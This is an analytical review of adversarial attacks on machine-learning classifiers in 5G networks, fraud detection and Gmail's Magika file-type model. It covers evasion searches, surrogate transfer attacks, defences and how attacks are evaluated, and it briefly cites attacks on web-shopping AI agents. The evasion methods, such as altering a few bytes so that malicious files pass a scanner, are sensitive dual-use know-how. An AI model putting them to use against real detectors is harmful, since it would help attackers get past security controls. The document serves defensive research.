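$$\mathbb{T}(M) = \frac{P_M}{P_{\hat{M}}}$$

Here $P$ is a measure of performance such as accuracy, and a good defence keeps the ratio close to 1. If hardening lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06. If $P$ measured error instead, a ratio above 1 would mean that hardening had improved the model.

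### Stricter demands from malware research

Pierazzi and colleagues developed their constraints mainly for software, where the attacker changes a real program instead of a recording. They ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints, which only partly match the conditions for raw data:

| Constraint | Example in software | Counterpart for recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
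| Available transformations | The attacker can add code but not remove it | Capability, and the constraints of the generating process |
| Preserved semantics | The malware still does its job | An assumption that the true answer stays the same |
| Plausibility | The code looks as though a person wrote it | None |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives a tool that removes unused code | Partial: the pipeline must not reject the data |

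Their list does not include integrity as a separate item. When someone actually sends a longer packet, the phone computes the checksum, so mismatched values are mainly a problem for people who edit recorded data.

The most important requirement missing from the conditions for raw data is preserved semantics. Pierazzi and colleagues check it with automated tests, because no general method can decide whether two programs behave identically. Nobody can run such tests on a packet capture. Random bytes at the end of a TCP packet become part of the message that the server receives, and on an encrypted connection the server would normally treat them as an error and close the connection. The subscriber would then no longer be browsing, and "active" might no longer be the correct label. The subscriber could avoid this by putting the bytes somewhere the server ignores, such as an unused field of a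 web request. So padding is feasible, but probably not in the form that Apruzzese and colleagues simulated.

Preprocessing can also defeat an attack that passes every other test. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on Android malware detectors that only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the permissions it needs. A defender can detect and remove permissions that the app never uses. In the abstract of a longer journal version, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts", which emphasises traces that reveal the manipulation. An operator might similarly filter out or ignore padding, and an outsider cannot rule this out. Plausibility probably matters less for traffic, since few people look at individual flows.

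Attacks can succeed even under strict constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues modified Android malware using automated software transplantation, which moves working code from one program into another. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both the well-known classifier DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking only a few minutes per app on average.

### Searching over the fields an attacker controls

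The subscriber in the flow experiment has to guess which change will work, but an attacker who gets feedback can search for one. *SAGE-5GC*, published by Manca, Scano and colleagues in April 2026, showed this with anomaly detectors for the 5G core, the central part of the network. The detectors learn what normal PFCP traffic looks like and flag packets that deviate from it. PFCP is the protocol that controls how the core forwards each subscriber's traffic.

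The study sets out rules for training and evaluating such detectors. For training, the researcher should:

- remove IP addresses, port numbers and other identifiers of a particular network;
- choose features with knowledge of the protocol;
- convert them into stable numbers and deal with missing values;
- train on harmless traffic only.

An evaluator should keep attacks as rare in the test traffic as they are in practice, and take that traffic from different sessions than the training traffic. The evaluator should also report results separately for each kind of attack, and test against attackers who adapt to the detector while keeping their packets valid and their attacks effective.

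The data came from 5G-Attacks, a public dataset of attacks on the 5G core. Manca and colleagues trained 12 detectors on 21,341 normal packets and tested them on 4,732 normal and 1,085 malicious ones. They also built four ensembles, each of which feeds five detectors' scores into another classifier.

Their attacker can inject PFCP packets into the core. She does not know which detector the operator uses, but she knows how it computes features, and she can see the anomaly score it gives each packet. This is far more access than a subscriber has. She chooses a set $J$ of fields that she can alter without breaking the protocol or her attack, and looks for a feature vector $x'$ that differs from the original only in $J$ and minimises

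$$[D(x') - \tau]_+$$

where $D$ is the anomaly score, $\tau$ is the threshold for an alarm, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. At zero, the packet no longer triggers an alarm.

She finds $x'$ with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 20 candidates whose fields in $J$ have values drawn from earlier spoofed traffic. It then combines the candidates with the lowest scores, gives some of their fields new random values, and scores them again. The search ends when a candidate scores zero or after 100 candidates. The table shows results for one of the team's two variants, differential evolution. Scaling here means adjusting each numerical feature so that extreme values have less influence.

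| Detector | F1, unscaled | Evasion, unscaled | F1, scaled | Evasion, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram-based (HBOS) | 0.978 | 98.4% | 0.903 | 0.0% |
| Isolation forest | 0.771 | 49.0% | 0.783 | 0.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.695 | 100.0% | 0.695 | 0.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.560 | 100.0% | 0.523 | 100.0% |
| Principal components | 0.495 | 0.0% | 0.496 | 0.0% |
| Ensemble Ens-HKLIP | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.992 | 50.0% |

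When the features were unscaled, the most accurate detectors were among the easiest to evade, so a good F1 score is weak evidence of security. Scaling often made evasion harder, but not always. A detector with a low evasion rate can still be poor. The detector based on principal components was never evaded, but it raised false alarms on 31% of normal packets. ECOD, a statistical detector, also had an evasion rate of 0%, but it missed almost half of the malicious packets before anyone had altered them. The evasion rate leaves out those misses because the search starts from packets that the detector has caught.

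A random search hardly ever succeeded, but Manca and colleagues gave it one attempt per packet, while the genetic search had up to 100. The difference may therefore be due as much to the number of attempts as to the method. The evasion rates also mainly describe one type of attack, because 1,026 of the 1,085 malicious test packets came from a flood of messages meant to overload the core.

The study does not follow all of its own rules. Malicious packets make up 19% of the test data, so they are not rare. The paper also states that the validation set contains no malicious packets, but its table lists 1,085. The ensembles' final classifier learned from this set, so it had probably seen examples of every attack in the test. That would help explain how the ensembles could detect forged session deletions that all 12 individual detectors missed on unscaled data.

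Manca and colleagues acknowledge that they did not turn the altered features back into packets that could be replayed on a network. They chose $J$ by hand, and whether a core would accept packets built from these features and suffer the intended damage remains untested. Although its limits were carefully chosen, the attack exists only in feature space, so it is weaker evidence than an edited packet capture.

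### Filtering invalid examples or preventing them

Another way to respect the constraints is to attack without them and throw away whatever turns out invalid. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how misleading this can be. They attacked models that detect card fraud or predict loan defaults, where the dependencies between fields are easy to write down. For a loan, the monthly instalment follows from the amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

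$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L \cdot r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}$$

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% monthly interest has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $298.93, or the lender can see that the record is wrong.

Zeng and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on a neural network and kept the data, the model and the maximum size of the change the same throughout. They varied only how they dealt with the constraints. In one version, they ignored the constraints during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards. In another, they repaired the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment. In a last version, they also froze the fields that the attacker could not influence, such as credit-bureau records. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged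 over three runs:

| Treatment of constraints | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS online payments | Sparkov simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Repair after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair, and freeze fields beyond the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

Filtering out the invalid loan records made the model look nearly immune because it removed almost all the successful attacks, but the model was as vulnerable as before. Zeng and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. It was 0.308 without an attack, 0.105 under attack, and 0.306 after they discarded the invalid records.

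The attack on loans succeeded more often when the attacker controlled fewer fields, because freezing the other fields prevented invalid records. With or without freezing, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but with repair alone, more than a quarter of those records broke a rule that the repair did not cover. Freezing barely weakened the attack because the model relied heavily on fields that borrowers can influence. For online payments, freezing fields reduced the successes from 93.7 to 4.3 because the model relied mostly on information outside the attacker's control. An assessment that skipped the capability condition would have exaggerated the danger there.

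The procedure also affected which type of model looked safest. Under a black-box attack on the online payments data, the neural network did best when Zeng and colleagues counted every altered record, but XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, did best when they counted only the records left after filtering. They did not run that attack with the constraints built in, so neither ranking shows which model would best withstand a competent fraudster. Their limit on the size of the change is also statistical and does not reflect what the change would cost the fraudster.

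A researcher can make the same mistake with network data. If she alters flow records, discards those with contradictory values and finds few successful attacks among the rest, she may only have shown that her method is bad at producing valid records.

### Reactions that are missing from a recording

Even a researcher whose edits are perfectly consistent assumes that everyone else would have behaved as they did in the recording. The servers never received the padded packets, so any change the researcher makes to their replies is a guess.

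The operator's system would also react to the attack. If the classifier mislabeled a subscriber's browsing as background traffic and the network gave her less bandwidth, her later downloads would slow down and her apps might repeat failed requests. Her next flows would look different even without more padding. Other subscribers might get the bandwidth she lost, which would change their traffic and, after a few weeks, the data the operator uses to retrain the model. An operator that noticed the padding could also block her. These reactions probably matter little when one phone adds a few bytes to one flow, but they matter more the longer an attack lasts and the more devices take part. A researcher needs a running system, such as a simulator or a testbed, to observe them.

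## An attacker with only subscriber devices: six 5G functions tested

A subscriber who pads her phone's traffic to mislead an ML system can see almost nothing of that system. Apruzzese and colleagues call such an attacker "myopic". Their threat model does not depend on what the ML component does, so they could test it on six network functions.

### What a myopic attacker can see and do

The myopic attacker wants to harm the operator by misleading one of its models. She knows some of the features the model uses, for instance from scientific papers, but not the model itself or its training data. She fully controls her own devices and can reprogram them, but she cannot alter the data once the network has received it.

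She also gets no usable feedback, because she can't see the model's answer, the other information that the network combines with it, or the resulting decision. She may notice that her connection has slowed down, but that could have many causes, so she can only guess which change might work.

Apruzzese and colleagues compare her with the attackers that other researchers usually assume:

| Attacker | What she knows | Sees the model's answers | Can optimise her change |
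|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model and features | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | Some features | Yes | Yes |
| Black-box | Nothing exactly | Yes | Yes |
| No-box | Features and training data | No | Yes, on a copy she trains |
| Myopic | Some features | No | No |

Other papers define these categories differently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al.), which has the same first author as the 5G study, quotes one paper whose white-box attacker knows the training data and another whose white-box attacker does not. Listing what an attacker knows is therefore safer than relying on a label such as "white-box".

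An attacker who can only guess may still be dangerous in 5G. A valid subscription is usually enough to connect a device, so she can add as many as she can pay for. An operator can stop a white-box attacker by keeping her out of its equipment, but it cannot shut out its own customers. Operators also sign service-level agreements, contracts that promise clients a certain quality and set penalties for missing it. According to the 5G study, even poor service on the attacker's own phone could justify a complaint to the regulator.

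The attacker's motive is less convincing, since she pays for several subscriptions and spoils her own service in the hope that the operator will be fined. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and discounts those that would not achieve what a real attacker wants. Some of the 5G attacks are open to that objection.

### How real attackers behave

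*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides the best evidence for assuming weak attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks known for decades.

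This sample could easily miss sophisticated attacks. A well-optimised adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so nobody would have checked it by hand. The team accept that some real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot prove it yet.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed only 320 queries but took the longest of the leading teams. The third-place team needed 608 queries but took the least time. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, but an attacker in a hurry might well prefer a faster method that uses more of them.

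Facebook's spam detector, another of their cases, is closer to 5G. It has four layers, which combine ML with other techniques. Because its response is delayed and depends on several layers, a spammer cannot easily tell which model caught her.

This evidence supports the assumption that attackers prefer low-effort tricks. It does not show that they attack without feedback, since a phisher can usually find out whether her page has been blocked. None of it concerns mobile networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls blind changes the most practical attacks on intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of gradient attacks, so it is not independent confirmation.

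Testing a weak attacker is also useful regardless of how real attackers behave. If an attacker can mislead a model by guessing, one with more knowledge can do at least as much. But a model that withstands guesses may still fail against an attacker who can query it.

### Six functions, six datasets

The results of the 5G study's six tests, all at the level of the attacker's own devices, are below. An LSTM is a neural network for sequences, and spectral efficiency is the amount of data a network transmits per unit of bandwidth.

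| Function | Public data | Model and baseline | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing by network flow | CTU-13, real | Random forest, accuracy 0.99, F1 0.81 | Length of packets from six devices | Strong effect on three devices, slight effect on three |
| Channel-quality prediction | ElasticMon, simulated | Random forest, accuracy 0.95 | Reported signal strength, or packets and bytes | Large loss from signal strength, none from packets or bytes alone |
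| Channel-quality prediction, online | Irish 5G traces, real | LSTM, one per trace | One false quality report per minute | Errors accumulate faster |
| Modulation recognition | RML2016.10a, simulated | Random forest, accuracy 0.82; neural network, 0.72 | 25 to 100 of 256 signal measurements | Both fail under large changes |
| Power allocation | PA-mMIMO, simulated | Neural network, spectral efficiency set to 100% at true positions | Reported position of one or two phones | Other phones in the cell lose 3% to 20% |
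| Slicing by service requirements | DeepSlice, simulated | Neural network, accuracy 1.00 | Day and hour | No effect |

Some devices are more useful than others for attacking the flow classifier. The attacker cannot tell which of her phones are useful, but she can connect more of them to improve her chances. Poisoning began to affect the whole network once padded flows had replaced at least half of her devices' training flows, even though those devices were only about 5% of the internal hosts.

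The channel-quality model estimates how well a phone is receiving, so that the base station can choose suitable transmission settings. The team replaced the reported signal strength with random values from the dataset, which lowered the accuracy considerably. Raising the packet count or the byte count alone had no effect. When both were raised, small increases did more harm than large ones, which the team called almost counterintuitive. An attacker who has to guess therefore cannot assume that a larger change will do more harm.

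In the online version, the LSTM keeps learning as new quality reports arrive. The attacker sent ten false reports in ten minutes. Reporting the lowest possible quality, zero, raised the cumulative error much more than reporting a value within three points of the truth. Each false report stays in the model's input for the next 30 predictions and also affects its updates. But every trace had its own LSTM, so the experiment measured only how much worse the predictions became for the attacker's own phone. A false report would also mislead a base station without ML, but the error lasts longer with the LSTM.

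For modulation recognition, the team trained two models on the same data, and the random forest resisted the attacks better than the neural network. This comparison is unusual, since *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* found that 78 of 88 papers on adversarial ML at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 considered only deep learning. Not all of the attacks in this test were really myopic. In one, which the team describes as a worst case, the attacker changed the 25 measurements that mattered most to the classifier, but a myopic attacker could not know which those are.

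The data for this test also fit 5G less well than the paper suggests. According to the paper, only digital modulation schemes were kept, but its appendix lists wideband FM, which is analogue. The list also omits the two QAM schemes in the original dataset, although 5G relies on QAM for fast connections.

DeepSlice is the only case where every attack failed. Its model assigns a slice based on eight features, including the packet-loss rate and the delay a service can tolerate. Apruzzese and colleagues assume that a subscriber can influence only the day and hour of her connection, and no combination of the two changed the result. They call the system "secure by design" against myopic attackers.

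The perfect baseline calls for caution because DeepSlice derived its data from the 5G specifications, so the model may simply have learned a fixed rule that ignores the time of day. The attacker also probably controls more than the study assumed. One feature is the device's category, and phones normally report their own capabilities to the network. An attacker who can reprogram a phone might be able to report a false category, but the study did not test this.

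The underlying idea is still sound, because an attacker cannot mislead a model through features they cannot change. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) supports it with experiments on phishing websites. Robustness depended on the easiest manipulation still available to the attacker, whatever the type of model. The paper recommends relying on signals that are hard to fake, even if ordinary accuracy suffers.

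### Power allocation: correct answers to false positions

The power-allocation test differs from the others because the model makes no mistake. Each of the four simulated base stations serves five phones. The phones report their GPS positions, and a neural network sets the power for each phone. A distant phone needs more power than a nearby one for the same service.

The attacker leaves her phone where it is but reports positions further and further from the base station, so the network gives her more power and the other phones in her cell less. Her spectral efficiency rises by about 3%, while theirs falls by 3% to 20%. Her motive is simply to get better service for herself.

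Let $p$ be the true positions of all the phones, $p'$ the reported ones, and $g$ the rule that gives the right allocation for any set of positions. The model has learned $g$, so it returns

$$M(p') = g(p')$$

which is the correct answer for the positions it received. The network needed $g(p)$. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the false positions as unsuccessful adversarial examples that nevertheless achieve the attacker's goal. Elsewhere in the paper they say that all their cases are adversarial attacks by definition. Both statements can be true, depending on whether one judges the model's answer by the reported positions or the real ones.

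The attack would work just as well if the operator replaced the neural network with an exact calculation of $g$, because the weakness lies mainly in trusting what phones report. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data, is unlikely to help. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022) found that it made such a model much more robust against gradient-based attacks. To resist this attack, however, the model would have to stop giving extra power to phones that report a distant position, including those that really are far away. The operator could check the positions instead. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that this would stop the attack, but warn that such checks are costly, can be broken, and may slow the system down enough to cancel the benefit of using ML.

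When two attackers in different cells cooperated, both gained at the expense of other phones in their cells. The average for a whole cell sometimes fell and sometimes rose slightly, but the two cells without an attacker did worse. An operator monitoring only cell averages could miss part of the harm.

The team also compared its result with an earlier attack on the same neural network, described in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021). That attacker controls the positions of all 20 phones and moves them by centimetres. According to the 5G study, this can reduce spectral efficiency by up to 60% if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, and by up to 20% in a black-box attack. The team was surprised that a single phone could do about as much damage as the black-box attacker.

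The comparison is less surprising given that the single phone pretends to move much further and that its 20% is the loss of the worst-affected neighbour. Manoj and colleagues also summarise their results in a different unit, the share of attacks that lead to infeasible solutions, which reached 86% with full knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021), used perturbations that work on many inputs and succeeded in up to 60% of white-box cases and 40% of black-box cases. Converting any of these percentages into lost service for a subscriber would require further assumptions.

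### What the defences achieved and cost

The 5G study tested defences for three of the six functions. Since no subscriber could mislead the DeepSlice model, the study tested that model's defences against an insider who changes the permitted delay, the packet-loss rate or both. Defensive distillation trains a new model on the probabilities that an earlier model assigns. As before, a ratio $\mathbb{T}(M) = P_M / P_{\hat{M}}$ above 1 means hardening worsened ordinary performance.

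| Function | Defence | $\mathbb{T}$ | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing by network flow | Defensive distillation | 0.97 | None |
| Channel-quality prediction | Adversarial training | 1.01 | Protected against all variants |
| Channel-quality prediction | Feature removal | 1.00 to 1.01 | Stopped all variants |
| DeepSlice, insider | Adversarial training | 1.00 | Little protection |
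| DeepSlice, insider | Feature removal | 1.00 for loss rate, 1.50 for both features | Stopped all variants |

The ratio of 0.97, the original model's score divided by the hardened model's, cannot refer to accuracy, although the paper states that it does. The original model's accuracy was 0.99, so the hardened model's would have to be 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1. The ratio is possible for the F1 score, which would then have risen from 0.81 to about 0.84.

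The good results for channel quality depend on the defender predicting each attack correctly. The team assumed this, and trained the model on the same kinds of changes that they later used against it. Feature removal is bound to work if the operator removes every feature that the attack changes, but it can reduce accuracy. For channel quality, accuracy barely fell even without the signal readings, so the forest must have had the same information from other features. Judging by their names, these include packet sequence numbers and the radio frame number. If these counters revealed when a sample was recorded, the model may have learned patterns in the recording instead of the radio conditions, and an operator could not expect to lose so little accuracy. For DeepSlice, the ratio of 1.50 means that accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

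Whether a given ratio is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Sanon, Sant and Schotten (2025), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, repeat an example from earlier work. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are adversarial, a robust replacement has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. That figure is 95% of the remaining 99%, so it assumes that every attack on the original model succeeds. For a share $a$ of adversarial inputs, hardening improves overall accuracy only if

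$$P_{\hat{M}} > (1-a)\,P_M \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{T}(M) < \frac{1}{1-a}$$

provided that the hardened model is as accurate on adversarial inputs as on ordinary ones. At 1%, the limit is about 1.01, so adversarial training for channel quality would roughly break even. Removing both features from DeepSlice would pay only if more than a third of its inputs were adversarial. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly. Sanon and colleagues point out that errors caused by attackers can do much more damage, as in loan fraud, and then a less favourable ratio may be acceptable.

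### Whether real networks are in danger

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that myopic attacks can break five of the six systems and that real 5G networks are endangered. Their evidence for the second claim is the prototypes and the interviews with operators. They report that "several" operators acknowledged the threat, but not how many, what they were asked, or whether they already ran such models. An operator can judge well whether a phone could send false signal readings, but predicting how a model would respond to them is harder, particularly if the operator has not built one yet.

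The paper is more cautious about individual models and does not claim that every deployed model is vulnerable. It reports attacks on only one model per function, except in modulation recognition, where two models differed in how well they withstood the same changes. That difference supports the paper's caution. The paper also suggests that an operator that chose a slightly less accurate model might be safer.

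"Broken" also covers very different outcomes. In four of the five cases, it means a model's predictions became worse. Only the power-allocation test measured the service that phones received. None of the tests estimated the contractual penalties that are supposed to make the attack worthwhile, which the paper leaves to future research. The study gives an operator good reason to check how its models respond to data that phones control, but it does not establish how much harm a subscriber could do to a running network.

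### What 5G research has added since 2022

Much of the later work assumes attackers with better access. One reason is Open RAN, a design for the radio part of the network that lets third-party applications use its data. *Rogue Cell* (2025) classifies attacks on such networks by who launches them, including malicious applications and subscriber devices. The attacker it studies is an untrusted cell. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) reports that its attack worked despite defensive distillation and adversarial training. In the 2022 study, distillation also did poorly, but adversarial training did well. The newer result casts some doubt on that second finding, although its attacker has far more access than a subscriber. The attacker in SAGE-5GC, the 2026 study of the 5G core, could see anomaly scores, which a myopic attacker cannot.

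*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which uses data from 5G networks, still relies on the older categories, describing only white-box and black-box attackers. None of these studies repeats the six tests on an operator's network, the setting that matters most, so the 2022 results have been neither confirmed nor refuted there.

Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* states that mobile networks have begun to use AI and ML. As a manufacturer, Ericsson is well placed to know this, but it also has an interest in presenting its products as up to date. Sanon and colleagues found in 2025 that real datasets were scarce and ML was still not widely used in live mobile networks, which made the impact of attacks hard to judge.

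## Attacking a surrogate model in place of the hidden one

The models that Apruzzese and colleagues trained for the 5G study were surrogate models, which a researcher attacks in place of the target's hidden model. An attack built on a surrogate and then used against another model is called a transfer attack. The best evidence on how often transfer attacks succeed comes from researchers who could also test the target.

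### Building a surrogate

A good surrogate resembles the target in its architecture, preprocessing and training data. Papers and public code often reveal the first two, but companies rarely publish their training data. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by how far the attacker's data overlap with the target's. Most of the transfer attacks assume the attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of data from a different distribution, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. A researcher who studies an operator's network through public recordings of other networks is also in this position.

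Anyone who can query the target can build a surrogate that matches it more closely. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) trains surrogates on the outputs of 11 real antivirus products, which label each file only as malicious or benign. Someone who buys a product can do the same by querying her own copy.

### How the attack works and why it may carry over

Suppose the attacker has $N$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_N$ and an input $x$ with the correct label $y$. She looks for a permitted change $\delta$ that makes their average loss as large as possible:

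$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The loss $L$ grows as a model's output moves away from the correct answer. With $N=1$, this is an ordinary white-box attack on a single surrogate. Whether there is one surrogate or several, the attacker then tries the finished input on the target.

The attack can also work on the target because models trained for the same task on similar data often make similar mistakes. If their gradients point in similar directions, a change to the input that causes an error in one model also pushes the other towards an error. But an attack on a single surrogate may exploit a weakness that the target doesn't share.

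Averaging reduces the influence of the quirks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, show this for gradients computed from different crops of an image, and the same algebra applies to gradients from different models. Write each gradient as $g_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is the shared part and $\xi_i$ the quirk. If the quirks have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the averaged gradient is at most

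$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

With ten uncorrelated surrogates, the limit is a tenth of the original variance. If the surrogates have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the limit is 55%, and adding more surrogates cannot bring it below 50%. Copies that differ only in their random starting values may therefore help less than models of different kinds.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied shopping agents that read web pages as images. Attacks built on a single surrogate fooled GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the surrogate. Combining the two surrogates raised the rate to 41%, but adding two more models raised it by only four more points. The paper describes these figures as rounded and merely descriptive.

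### An attacker's tool and a researcher's estimate

An attacker uses a surrogate to find inputs that might work. She does not need to know her success rate in advance, and she may be able to fail many times. If each malicious file had a 35% chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, she would have a 73% chance of getting at least one of three files through. The attempts would probably not be independent, though, since files built on the same surrogate may fail for the same reason.

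A researcher who cannot reach the target estimates its robustness from the attack's success rate on the surrogate. If the attack fails, the target may be robust, the surrogate may be unlike the target, or the attack may be badly made. If the attack succeeds, the target may still have a preprocessing step that would stop it.

In the 5G study, the team used its flow classifier only as an estimate of the hidden one, because the attacker being modelled, a myopic subscriber, used no surrogate. If the team had optimised the padding on its own random forest, it would have tested an attacker with more knowledge than that subscriber.

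You also can't tell from a group's success rate which inputs will work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model. This matters more to an attacker who gets only one attempt than to a researcher who wants to know the average risk.

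### Magika and Gmail

Nasr and colleagues' study of Magika, Gmail's file-type model, is unusually informative because they could compare surrogates with the real model. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, and assigns the file one of 113 types, which Gmail uses to choose a scanner. The researchers tested ten files of each type.

Gmail was running the published version of Magika, so the researchers started with the exact weights. They used gradients to find the most influential bytes, tried new values for them, kept the best change and repeated. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files.

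Many of those files would no longer have opened. In a second test, on seven common formats including PDF, ZIP and Office documents, the team changed only parts that programs ignore or treat as free text, such as comments. The attack had to change 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time, and with more changes it always succeeded. The team confirmed that the malware still worked in the files from its Gmail demonstration but did not check the others, so the 90% measures how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often it delivered working malware.

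They then asked what would happen if Google kept its production weights secret. They collected 20 million files from sources like those Google had used and trained copies of Magika on them, varying the random starting values and data order. An attack that changed ten bytes and was built on one copy fooled another only 35% of the time. The paper compares this with 90% for an attack on the exact weights, but that attack changed five bytes. With ten, it fooled Magika on nearly every file, so secrecy helped more than the comparison suggests.

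Attacks transferred only about a third of the time, even though this surrogate had the published architecture and millions of similar files. A 5G researcher is unlikely to have a surrogate that close. But ten bytes is a very small change, and a subscriber who pads every packet changes her traffic much more, which may make transfer easier.

With more copies, the attack succeeded almost as often as it did with the exact weights. Fewer attacks transferred when the target's architecture differed from that of the attacker's single model. The attacker could partly compensate by training surrogates with varied numbers and sizes of layers, each at least 95% accurate.

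Several other defences also failed against an attacker with enough computing power. In one, the production model read its bytes from secret positions in the file, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies with guessed positions succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial training helped against small changes, but it lowered ordinary accuracy from 99% to 97% when the model trained on 10-byte changes, and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

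The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles each input with one round of AES encryption and a secret key before passing it to the model, which is also trained on scrambled files. A small change to a file alters the scrambled version in ways that an attacker without the key cannot predict. Nasr and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker with 512 copies of the model trained under other keys.

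| Attacker's position | Success in fooling the file-type model |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, file may break | 90% with 5 bytes |
| Exact weights, file stays valid | 90% with 13 bytes |
| One retrained copy | 35% with 10 bytes |
| Many copies, against the deployed defence | 20% with 50 bytes |

One round reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than a microsecond per file, while more rounds made the model much worse. The defence does not protect against someone who obtains the key, and even random changes cause errors if there are enough of them. An attacker who can query the production model does better than one who relies on surrogates.

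Before Gmail adopted the defence, the team tested the whole pipeline with Gmail's permission. They altered a malicious PDF so that both Magika and simpler file-type programs misidentified it, and Gmail delivered it to a second account they controlled. Gmail's filename rules limited the attack. Gmail blocked attachments with the extension for Windows programs before Magika saw them, and appeared to send anything named as a PDF to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika classified it. The team therefore had to remove the file's extension, and a recipient's computer may not be able to open a file without one. The test proves that the attack could get through, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would.

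An outsider with only the public model might not have known about the filename rules. After the change, she would also have been wrong about Gmail's model, because attacks that work on the public version should rarely work on it.

### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A researcher who fails to fool her surrogate may have used a poor attack. Most researchers take attacks from software libraries, whose quality varies widely. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine image classifiers, limiting each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image.

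They scored an attack by how small its successful changes were. For every size of change $\varepsilon$, they measured the share of images that the model still classified correctly, and took the area $A_a$ under the resulting curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack. They also constructed an ideal attack $a^*$ by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack had found. If $\rho$ is the model's accuracy without an attack and $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image, the score is

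$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}$$

For a model with an accuracy of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0 = 10$, the numerator and denominator both start from 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and another attack leaves 6, the second attack scores $(9 - 6)/(9 - 3) = 3/6$, or 50%.

In one group of tests, the original code of the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART restarted the search five times instead of once and used up its budget before trying smaller changes, so a larger budget might narrow the gap. In two groups of tests on a larger image dataset, however, the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that these two versions used different loss functions. Some other implementations crashed because of programming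 errors.

A researcher who picks a weak version of an attack would conclude that her model was robust. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool in practice. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks, they measured lower robustness in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

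AttackBench suggests checking that an attack always succeeds when it may change an input without limit. One implementation failed this check, fooling the models on only about 38% of images. For the flow classifier, a researcher could replace all the features of an active flow with those of a flow that the model labels passive. If the label does not change, her test code is broken. She should also combine several attacks, since none of those in AttackBench matched the ideal one.

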